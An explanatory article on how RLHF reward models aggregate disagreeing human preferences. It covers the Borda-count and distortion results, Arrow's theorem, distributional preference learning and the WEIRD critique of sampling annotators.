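# Group-level preference averages as a basis for aligning AI to human values

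## What does it mean to align an AI system to average preferences?

AI alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions, preferences and norms. For the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of this work relies on human judgement. Developers show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model to give more answers like the chosen one. The judges often disagree, but training combines their choices into a single scale of better and worse, so the finished model roughly reflects the average opinion of the people who judged.

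The usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers need something like it because a language model's first training only teaches it to continue text from the web. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows a large model at that stage completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar year 2009. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so RLHF uses people's ability to recognise acceptable behaviour, which is far easier than specifying it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

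### From comparisons to a trained system

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the textbook case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements. They first wrote examples of good answers, which the team used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to answer similarly. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team split each ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36 pairs). The team used those pairs to train a reward model, a second language model altered to return a numerical score for any prompt and answer. Finally, the first model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model towards answers with higher scores.

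Many opinions become one number when the team trains the reward model. That step relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one item to the other. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. In training, developers start with the choices and look for the scores that would have made those choices most probable. In practice, this means minimising $-\log P(\text{winner} \succ \text{loser})$ over all the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the model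 deliberately minimal. Using it does not require believing that human values are literally a single number.

Each record in the training data holds a prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer, but doesn't identify the annotator. Halpern and colleagues write that the method therefore treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting judgements as noisy readings of one common truth. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the judgement but isn't given to the reward model.

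An average preference score can hide whether people disagree with one another or are each undecided. Suppose 100 people compare a direct answer with one full of caveats, and 60 firmly prefer the direct one while 40 firmly prefer the other. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points. If instead all 100 people are torn, and each would pick the direct answer six times in ten, the expected gap is the same. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the types of judge who made them, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

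Real data are less detailed than this. To save money, the InstructGPT team had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so a 60/40 split could not show up on any particular pair, only across thousands of similar ones. A reward model that uses one set of scores for everybody has to settle somewhere between the two groups. Strength of preference is also lost. Lambert notes that some early projects had judges rate it on an eight-point scale, then reduced the rating to a win or loss for training. So "average preference" here means something close to a share of votes. In the ideal case, the scores rank answers as the Borda count, an old voting rule, would.

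The reinforcement learning step can then turn a modest majority among the judges into near-unanimity in the system's behaviour. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution, the trained model's probability of producing an answer is proportional to its original probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where r is the answer's score and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. If a model was at first equally likely to give the direct answer and the hedged one, and the direct answer scores 0.41 higher, the trained model gives the direct answer 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10.

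Practice has changed since 2022, though less on this point than one might expect. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. AI systems also supply some of the preference judgements, though Lambert says the proportion is unknown for the latest models. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF, skips the separate reward model, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it has the same aggregation problem because it also lacks a theory of whose preferences count. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) still describes fitting a Bradley–Terry model to many annotators' choices as the typical way to build a reward model.

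### Preferences, values and norms

A comparison records which of two options a person prefers, but not why. For this reason, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept. Two people may both pick the direct answer, one because she is in a hurry and the other because he already knows the risks. On an unfamiliar topic, she may still want the short version while he may want every caveat, but no one could predict this from their identical votes.

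Values lie further back. The psychologist Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines them as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. A single act usually involves several. Going to church, in his example, may express tradition and conformity at the expense of hedonism and self-direction. A choice therefore shows how someone traded values off in one setting, and Schwartz thinks it hazardous to infer a person's basic priorities from a few specific opinions. (Reinforcement learning has its own technical "value", an estimate of future reward, which has nothing to do with ethics.)

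The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people prefer to follow such a rule on condition that they have certain expectations about one another, as summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*. A norm can therefore differ from what its followers like, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that some norms persist although they are widely unpopular. For example, everyone on a building site may find the safety briefing tedious and still expect the foreman to give it.

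Preference data mix these things. OpenAI instructed the InstructGPT contractors to reward epistemic humility, or readiness to admit uncertainty. The trained model then hedged too much, sometimes giving several possible answers to a simple question that had one fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly to blame. If they are right, some of the hedging came from a company's norm about good answers that contractors were paid to apply, and isn't evidence of what people like.

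### One person, one group, everyone

A claim about preferences can concern one person (the individual level), a defined set of people such as a country or an age group (the group level), or everyone (the population level). A measure may work at one level and fail at another. For example, Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, such as individualism, distinguish between countries but, according to Schwartz, not between individual people. Inferring facts about individuals from facts about their groups is called the ecological fallacy. Claims about everyone also need care, because psychologists have most often sampled populations that are WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic).

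Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, study how people judge whether a text is offensive, and they split each judgement into parts that correspond to these levels:

$$\text{a person's judgement} = \text{population baseline} + \text{group deviation} + \text{residual individual variation}$$

Suppose people rate from 0 to 10 how many caveats they want in an answer about medicines. The overall average is 5. People over 65 average 6, so their group deviation is +1. Rosa, a retired pharmacist of 70, answers 2, so her residual is −4. Taking age into account makes the estimate worse for Rosa, even though it improves the estimate for people over 65 as a whole. The deviation also depends on the question as well as the group. The same people might want fewer caveats than average in an answer about cookery.

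The residual includes Rosa's lasting taste as well as her mood, her tiredness and any misreading of the question. One answer is not enough to separate these, but several answers from Rosa to similar questions begin to, and only the lasting part would help a system serve her next time. Averaging over many people cancels the residual whatever its source. If residuals are independent, the variance of their average over *n* people is 1/*n* of the variance for one person, while a deviation that all members share does not shrink. A group average can therefore look stable even when individual answers vary widely.

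How much of the variation lies between groups is a matter of measurement, and the standard measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the between-group variance divided by the total variance:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

For a single question, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the variance of the group deviations divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the residuals. It is 0 when all groups have the same average, and 1 when the members of each group agree completely and all disagreement is between groups. Wang and colleagues report a closely related figure. In their three datasets, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. If an attribute explained 6.2%, predicting a person's label from their group's average instead of the overall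 average would reduce the typical (root-mean-square) error by about 3%.

### Predicting a person and deciding whom to follow

In the earlier example, 60% of users preferred direct answers and 40% preferred caveats. One question is how well this average predicts an individual user's preference. If we know nothing else about the user, the best guess is "direct", which is wrong 40% of the time. Knowing which group the user belongs to might improve the guess, for instance if most of the users who preferred caveats were new to the subject.

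To test how well pooled preferences predict other people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of choices in the held-out groups, against 72.4% in the groups they were trained on. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a new contractor's choices nearly as well as another contractor's choices would have. But the contractors came from the same few sources and worked from the same instructions, and OpenAI had screened them partly for agreement with its own researchers, so the result is weak evidence about users who differ from them.

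Even if a system predicts preferences perfectly, there is still a normative question of whether it should follow the group or the person, and the answer can depend on the situation. Suppose the system correctly predicts that Rosa wants no caveats. In a private chat, that seems like a good reason to leave them out, whatever other users want. If she is drafting a leaflet for all of a clinic's patients, her preference is one among many, because the same text has to serve everyone. Now suppose a user from the 60%, whose preference the average predicts correctly, asks about combining two medicines. A norm of warning people about dangerous combinations might still outweigh his wish for a short answer.

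It is also not obvious that the majority should win when a single policy has to cover everyone. The 60% lose a few seconds by reading a caveat, but some of the 40% may be harmed without one, and a majority vote ignores this difference. Ouyang and colleagues themselves doubt that aligning to the average labeller is always desirable, and suggest giving a minority's preferences more weight where a text affects that minority disproportionately. Compromise can also fail. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who wants formal answers and another who wants casual ones. A shared reward model scores the two styles about equally and satisfies neither user.

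Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would reject the choice between group and person as too narrow. They argue that a system should follow normative standards that suit its social role and that its stakeholders negotiate and agree on. This answers the normative question, and the arguments for and against it would be the same even if group averages predicted individuals perfectly. On this point, Lambert cites Hume's argument that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". But how well developers can predict preferences does limit what they can carry out. A developer who decides that the system should follow Rosa's preferences still has to find out what they are, and the simplest way may be to ask her.

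## What does a reward model learn when people disagree?

Training discards how strongly people prefer one answer to another, so a reward model fitted to pooled preferences can rank answers differently than their average value to people would. Economists call an answer's value to a person its utility. A reward model does not generally recover the mean of everyone's utilities, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear that an AI system learns average preferences.

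### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against its rivals. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

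The proof is short. Training moves an answer's score $r_a$ up or down until neither direction improves the fit. At that point the predicted win rate of the answer, averaged over its rivals, equals the actual one:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}P(a\succ b) = \text{Borda}(a)$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, and an answer's comparison with itself counts as a tie. The left-hand side rises with $r_a$ and is the same function of the score for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Only the averages have to match, so a reward model can be wrong about every pair and still satisfy the equation if its errors cancel.

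The theorem covers every kind of hidden context, including the judge's identity, the judge's mood, the day of the week, and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful answer or the less harmful one. Training treats all of these alike, so a reward model can learn the same scores from two groups of judges who disagree as from one group working from two sets of instructions.

Another result of Siththaranjan and colleagues helps show how Borda count differs from mean utility. An answer's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each person's ranking of all the answers, rather than the average of each person's utility for it. An answer that would change one person's life therefore counts the same as an answer that someone else finds very slightly better than the rest, because each is at the top of that person's ranking. This is sometimes a good thing, since a system that catered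 to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. Borda count also favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate, and Halpern and colleagues report the classic complaint that it rewards blandness.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and discard the margin, so a 51% win counts as much as a unanimous one. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in head-to-head majority votes.

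### When frequent wins and high utility come apart

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help American school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a government aid programme for low-income students. 80% of the customers come from high-income families and would rather see something else. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them gains 1 unit of utility if the chatbot leaves the information out, while each low-income student gains 10 units if the chatbot includes it.

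| | Leave it out | Include it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility to each high-income student (80%) | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to each low-income student (20%) | 0 | 10 |
| Mean utility | 0.8 | 2 |
| Win rate | 80% | 20% |

Including the information has the higher mean utility, but leaving it out wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores leaving it out ln(80/20), or about 1.39 points, higher. Changing the 10 to 1,000 would not change the reward model. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the preference for leaving the information out. With β = 5, a chatbot that starts out equally likely to include the information or leave it out ends up leaving it out 99.9% of the time.

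A reward model can depart from mean utility even when the majority agrees with mean utility on every pair, so majority rule alone doesn't explain the problem. In an example from the same paper, 60% of judges value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer B is worth 3 to 90% of judges and 1 to the others, and answer C is worth 2 to everyone. The means are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats each rival 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, so the majority ranks the answers A, B, C, as the means do. But the reward model puts B first, because B wins 65% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%.

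A is also the favourite of 60% of judges, so RLHF can fail to select an answer that a majority likes best. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) works through more cases like this. A's supporters also have an incentive to lie. If they pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 35%, C's would rise to 55%, and A would win.

These results don't show that reward models usually get the order wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the reward model ranks answers by mean utility if people's deviations from the mean are independent from one answer to the next and have the same distribution for every answer (plus a mild technical condition). These conditions seem to fit random error or small differences in taste over wording, but they fit the Pell Grant example poorly because one answer there matters enormously to a particular group. Developers could also recover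 the mean by asking people to rate answers numerically and fitting the ratings by least squares, but only if a rating of 10 meant the same amount of benefit for everyone who gave it.

### What a 50% win rate can mean

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always identify the order of mean utilities from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it uses. Their proof uses two populations in which answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, half the people value answer B at 3 and half at −1, so its mean is 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its mean is −1. Judges in both populations choose B over A half the time. Any algorithm that uses only these choices must return the same ranking for both populations, so it will be wrong about at least one.

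As the earlier 60/40 example illustrated, the same data also don't show whether judges disagree with one another or are each undecided. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly how much a win rate leaves open. A 50% rate could come from two lasting camps, from judges who each waver from one moment to the next, from judges who have no preference but have to click something, or from many mixtures of these. Only a unanimous result removes the ambiguity.

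This matters because the sensible response differs. A developer should average out wavering, might personalise for lasting camps, and might ask a further question if people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that anonymous forced choices can't settle which response is right, however many there are, but that two changes to data collection can:

- Ask some judges the same question twice. With two lasting camps, a pair of randomly chosen people disagree half the time and one person never disagrees with herself. If everyone is wavering, both rates are 50%. The gap between the rates measures lasting disagreement.
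- Let judges answer "no preference", which measures indifference directly.

The calculation for repeated questions assumes that, given a judge's lasting views, her second answer doesn't depend on her first. In practice she may repeat her first answer from memory, which would make disagreement look more lasting than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on synthetic data built to match the theory, so it is unknown how well the estimates work with real judges.

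A third change is to offer three answers instead of two. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population whose two halves have exactly opposite tastes and confirm that every pair of answers comes out at 50%. If half the judges prefer fewer caveats and half prefer more, they can instead pick their favourite from answers with no caveats, some caveats and many caveats. When each step towards the end they like is worth three points on the Bradley–Terry scale, the answers at the two ends get about 48% of the choices each and the middle one gets 5%, whereas indifferent judges would give each answer a third. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem to show that one such choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes, given unlimited people, sufficiently varied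 answers, and utilities that are weighted sums of known features. The assumption about utilities is strong for free text, and the distribution still doesn't reveal which taste a given user has.

*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports simulations of a population with two subgroups that had opposed preferences over five attributes. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone had weights close to zero, as though no attribute mattered. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the population as a whole and 0.06 to 0.07 within the subgroups. If those errors are in predicted probabilities, the subgroup error is roughly what one gets by predicting 50% for a choice that a subgroup makes 75% of the time. In separate runs, the ratio of subgroup error to overall error rose from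 1.08 to 4.32 as the subgroups grew more different. Because the simulation makes the two groups as opposed as possible, it shows that a good overall fit can hide a bad fit for everyone, but not how often this happens with real preference data.

### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how large the gap between winning preference comparisons and providing utility can get. They define a training method's distortion as the best achievable mean utility divided by the mean utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible mean utility, and a method with a distortion of 2 could deliver only half of it.

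They put every utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own. How reliably people choose what they value more depends on a sharpness parameter, here *s* (the paper's β):

$$P(\text{a person prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(u_a-u_b)}}$$

Errors are useful because people make more of them when less is at stake, so their error rate indicates how much they care. In a rescaled version of the Pell Grant example, the low-income students gain 1 and the others gain 0.1. If everyone always chooses what benefits them, leaving the information out wins 80% of the time. It wins 58% of the time at *s* = 10 and 47% at *s* = 1, where the reward model gets the order right. The problem returns as *s* grows because the low-income students' choices become almost certain, and a probability close to 100% can't rise much further to reflect a stronger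 preference.

Gölz and colleagues suggest that a person might pick the worst possible answer over the best one about 1% of the time, which corresponds to *s* ≈ 4.6. At that value, the Pell Grant example narrowly gives the right result, since leaving the information out wins 49% of the time. Their bounds on distortion for this *s* are as follows.

| | No limit on how far training changes the model | Training must keep the model close to its starting point |
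|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least 2.34 | at least 2.34 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and direct preference optimisation | more than 2.34, at most 5.5 | can grow exponentially with *s* |

The figure of 2.34 comes from the formula $\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$, and 5.5 is its square. No method can improve on the formula's bound when there are many possible answers. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one answer at 1 and the rest at 0, while the majority values that answer at 0 and each of the others slightly above 0. With the right proportions, every comparison splits 50-50. The minority's answer has 2.34 times the mean utility of any other, but the data don't distinguish it from the rest.

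Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does as well as any method can. Developers look for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time, instead of using scores. Direct preference optimisation does no better than RLHF, because in this analysis it produces the same result.

The bottom-right entry of the table is alarming, and an example shows how such a loss can arise. Suppose 96% of users value answer C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while 4% value B at 1 and the others at 0. At *s* = 4.6, A beats B in 70% of direct comparisons. But suppose almost all the comparisons in the data involve C, which easily beats both. B wins 4.9% of the time against C and A wins 4.6%, so the reward model scores B above A. If the model being trained hardly ever produced C beforehand, and training can't move it far, the choice is between A and B, and it ends up producing B. Mean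 utility is then 0.04 instead of the 0.21 that A would give, a fivefold loss. At *s* = 10, a similar construction gives a loss of more than 300-fold.

In this example, judges spend their time on an answer that the model almost never gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. When the compared answers come from the same distribution as the model's own outputs, a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores has a distortion proportional to *s*, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. When the distributions differ, the loss grows with the size of the mismatch. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the second is best read as a refinement of the first. InstructGPT's contractors compared the model's own answers, which is close to the case where the distributions match. A developer who reuses comparisons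 of another model's answers may have a larger mismatch.

The newer result removes much of the case that disagreement among users ruins RLHF on average. But it does little to reassure minorities, because mean utility can be high even when a small group is served very badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) therefore extends the guarantee to groups. Its method gives different mixes of answers to users from different groups, and achieves the optimal bound for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the model can give it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

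One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with the method and 1.28 with NLHF. Both are far below the theoretical worst case, which describes populations constructed to make distortion high. Choosing among four coffees is also very different from open-ended conversation.

### Does Arrow's theorem apply?

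Critics of preference averaging often appeal to Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1950. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is transitive: if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
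- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B (the Pareto condition).
- The group ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

Mishra, in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), applies this directly to RLHF and concludes that any rule meeting the other conditions must give all authority to one judge. That claim is easiest to assess by starting with the idealised reward model of the Borda theorem and judges who always choose according to their own rankings.

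Such a reward model accepts any combination of rankings, and no judge dictates the result, because the data don't identify judges. Its scores are numbers, so its ranking is always transitive, even when majority preferences aren't. Suppose a third of judges rank a direct answer first, a hedged one second and a humorous one third. Another third rank them hedged, humorous, direct, and the rest rank them humorous, direct, hedged. The direct answer then beats the hedged one, the hedged beats the humorous, and the humorous beats the direct, each by two to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that no reward model can represent a cycle like this. Bradley–Terry training gives all three answers the same score, and so predicts a 50% chance of winning for each answer in comparisons that actually split 67 to 33.

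The Pareto condition also holds, as long as each answer can have its own independent score. It can fail in real reward models, which compute scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) proves that when scores are weighted sums of fixed features, Bradley–Terry training can rank A below B even though every judge prefers A. The proof, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* restates, relies on two answers that differ by a vanishingly small amount. This is a real defect, but it comes from the limited flexibility of the scoring formula, not from Arrow's theorem.

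The condition that fails is independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the earlier example with utilities of 10, 3 and 2, the reward model placed B above A only because B did so well against C. Remove C from the data and A comes out on top. Language models make this more than a curiosity, because they often generate many near-copies of one answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of near-copies can change the scores of other answers, even though it reflects how developers sampled the answers and not what anyone prefers. (Confusingly, there is another condition with the same name, about how an individual's choice probabilities respond to new options. Bradley–Terry models assume that one, and *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that people's choices between texts violate it.)

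So Arrow's theorem does apply to the idealised reward model, which avoids dictatorship by violating independence. This doesn't make aggregating preferences hopeless, because the theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, and developers can collect more information than that. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which starts from utilities that measure strength of preference. Suppose individuals and society both satisfy the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Then society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. This removes Arrow's obstacle, but someone still has to measure those utilities on a common scale.

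A reward model also differs from an election in that it must score answers no judge has seen, and small differences in score may not matter. For these reasons, Dai and Fleisig argue in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) that some classical conditions must be carefully reformulated and that others may not apply at all.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, concedes that Arrow's conditions don't transfer directly but keeps what she considers the core insight, that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral between values. That insight is right, but the Borda theorem supports it better than Arrow's does, because it identifies the choice RLHF makes, which is to count every judge's percentiles equally and ignore how strong their preferences are.

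### Learning a distribution instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is distributional preference learning (DPL). Their reward model returns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. In the simpler version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted win rate is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

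where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. Both learn from the same pairwise choices as an ordinary reward model.

Yes-or-no choices can reveal a spread in the scores judges would give an answer if that answer is compared with many others. If it wins about half the time against poor and excellent answers alike, a wide distribution of scores can explain the pattern, but no single score can. In a synthetic test where half of the simulated judges loved certain options and half found them worthless, DPL correctly gave those options wide distributions.

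The main experiment used a dataset from Anthropic in which people had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data for the opposite aim, because the prompts would otherwise have revealed which aim applied. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on data that didn't state the aim behind each judgement. DPL detected the mixture, as the visible text explained a 0.53 share of the variation in the combined data, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for harmlessness data alone.

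The same models scored 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The ten-score version of DPL preferred it 32% of the time when answers were ranked by their average scores. When the researchers instead ranked answers by a pessimistic score, the bottom 1% of each distribution, the rate fell to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was then 66%, against 68% for the ordinary reward model. This is good evidence that DPL can detect conflicting instructions, but it is weaker evidence about disagreement between people, because the hidden context was an aim and not a person.

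DPL can't recover information that the comparisons lack. If people split evenly between two answers and there is no other data, equal means fit perfectly, whatever the standard deviations. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the scores have no absolute scale and can't show how much anyone gains. A wide distribution might reflect two opposed groups or many undecided people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says DPL preserves the disagreement that a single score averages away, but DPL preserves only the amount of disagreement, not who disagrees with whom. To learn that, developers need methods that fit separate groups, such as MaxMin-RLHF, or personalised reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the conditions under which DPL recovers the true distribution.

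Pessimistic scoring also has a drawback, because it penalises every disputed answer, including the ones a minority badly needs. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot would still leave the information out even if DPL somehow learned the true means and standard deviations. Including the information has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, so its pessimistic score is about −7.3. Leaving it out has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its score is higher, at about −0.1.

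## Whose preferences are in the average?

An answer's Borda count depends on who does the comparing. Suppose, as before, that 60% of a chatbot's users prefer direct answers to hedged ones, but the developer hires judges of whom 70% prefer hedged ones. The reward model then scores the hedged answer ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points, higher, and training steers the chatbot towards hedged answers, which most users like less. Hiring more judges from the same source would give a more precise estimate of that group's preferences, but it wouldn't correct the error. Because the data are anonymous, nobody can spot the problem from them alone.

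### The WEIRD critique

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before RLHF. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) objected that their colleagues made claims about humans in general after studying a very small part of humanity. They cite a count of papers in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States. In the main journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. *Accelerating the science and practice of psychology beyond WEIRD biases* reports little change in a recount for 2014 to 2018, when up to 93% of participants came from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries and 62% from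 the United States.

A narrow sample can mislead because people in different populations often respond differently, and Western students are often not near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues found both patterns when they reviewed experiments that compared populations. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, the largest effect in any of 16 societies, while San foragers in the Kalahari did not experience the illusion.

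Another example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. Participants in industrialised countries, mostly students, typically offer 40% to 50% and often reject offers below 30%. Some researchers took this as evidence of an evolved human sense of fairness. But when anthropologists and economists ran such games in 23 small-scale societies, people in some of the smallest made low offers, and the other players accepted them.

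Westerners also differed among themselves. In a survey of six Western countries, only Americans preferred a choice of 50 ice cream flavours to a choice of 10. Among Americans, college graduates reasoned about morality almost entirely in terms of individual autonomy, while people without degrees also appealed to community and divinity. So a team of annotators who all have degrees can be unrepresentative even of its own country.

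The review's argument about sampling applies to AI. Anyone who generalises from a narrow group needs evidence that the group resembles everyone else. But the review is not evidence about what people want from a chatbot. Henrich and colleagues deliberately left out personal values, because researchers already expected those to vary, and looked at traits that many had assumed to be universal. They also expected people everywhere to have a great deal in common.

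Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, accept that psychologists recruit too narrowly, but suspect that some of the differences between societies come from how people understood the experiments. The Lamalera, who hunt collectively, made generous offers in the ultimatum game, perhaps because they saw the money as shared property. The Tsimane, who farm alone, may have seen it as their own. The same doubt applies to preference data, since two groups of judges who want the same thing can choose different answers because they read the prompt differently.

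The differences may also be less common than the critique suggests. Many Labs 2, which repeated 28 psychology studies with 15,305 people in 36 countries, found that only three of the effects varied significantly between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), who include all three researchers behind the 2010 critique, respond in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* that the project was badly suited to finding such variation. They note that 39% of its participants were in the United States and that it recruited everywhere through universities or an online work platform. The objection is fair, but the conclusions barely changed when they reanalysed the data with better measures of culture. The data don't settle how common the differences are.

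Others object to the label. Ghai (2021), in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, argues that the world's population does not split neatly into WEIRD and non-WEIRD people. Apicella, Norenzayan and Henrich (2020), two of whom helped coin the label, had already made much the same point in *Beyond WEIRD*. They describe the label as a way to remind researchers who their participants are, and regret that some people have turned it into a binary scientific category.

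### The first tests of language models

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, applied the critique to AI. They put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT, sampling 1,000 responses to each, and calculated how closely its answers tracked the national averages across all the questions, using data from 94,278 people in 65 nations. The further a nation was from the United States culturally, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations with an existing measure of cultural distance). Similarity to GPT rose with national income per head (a correlation of 0.85). GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

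These are correlations between national averages, so we can infer little from them about how well GPT's answers match any particular American's. GPT was also an outlier compared with every human population on some of the dimensions that Atari and colleagues extracted from the data, so its answers were not simply those of a typical American.

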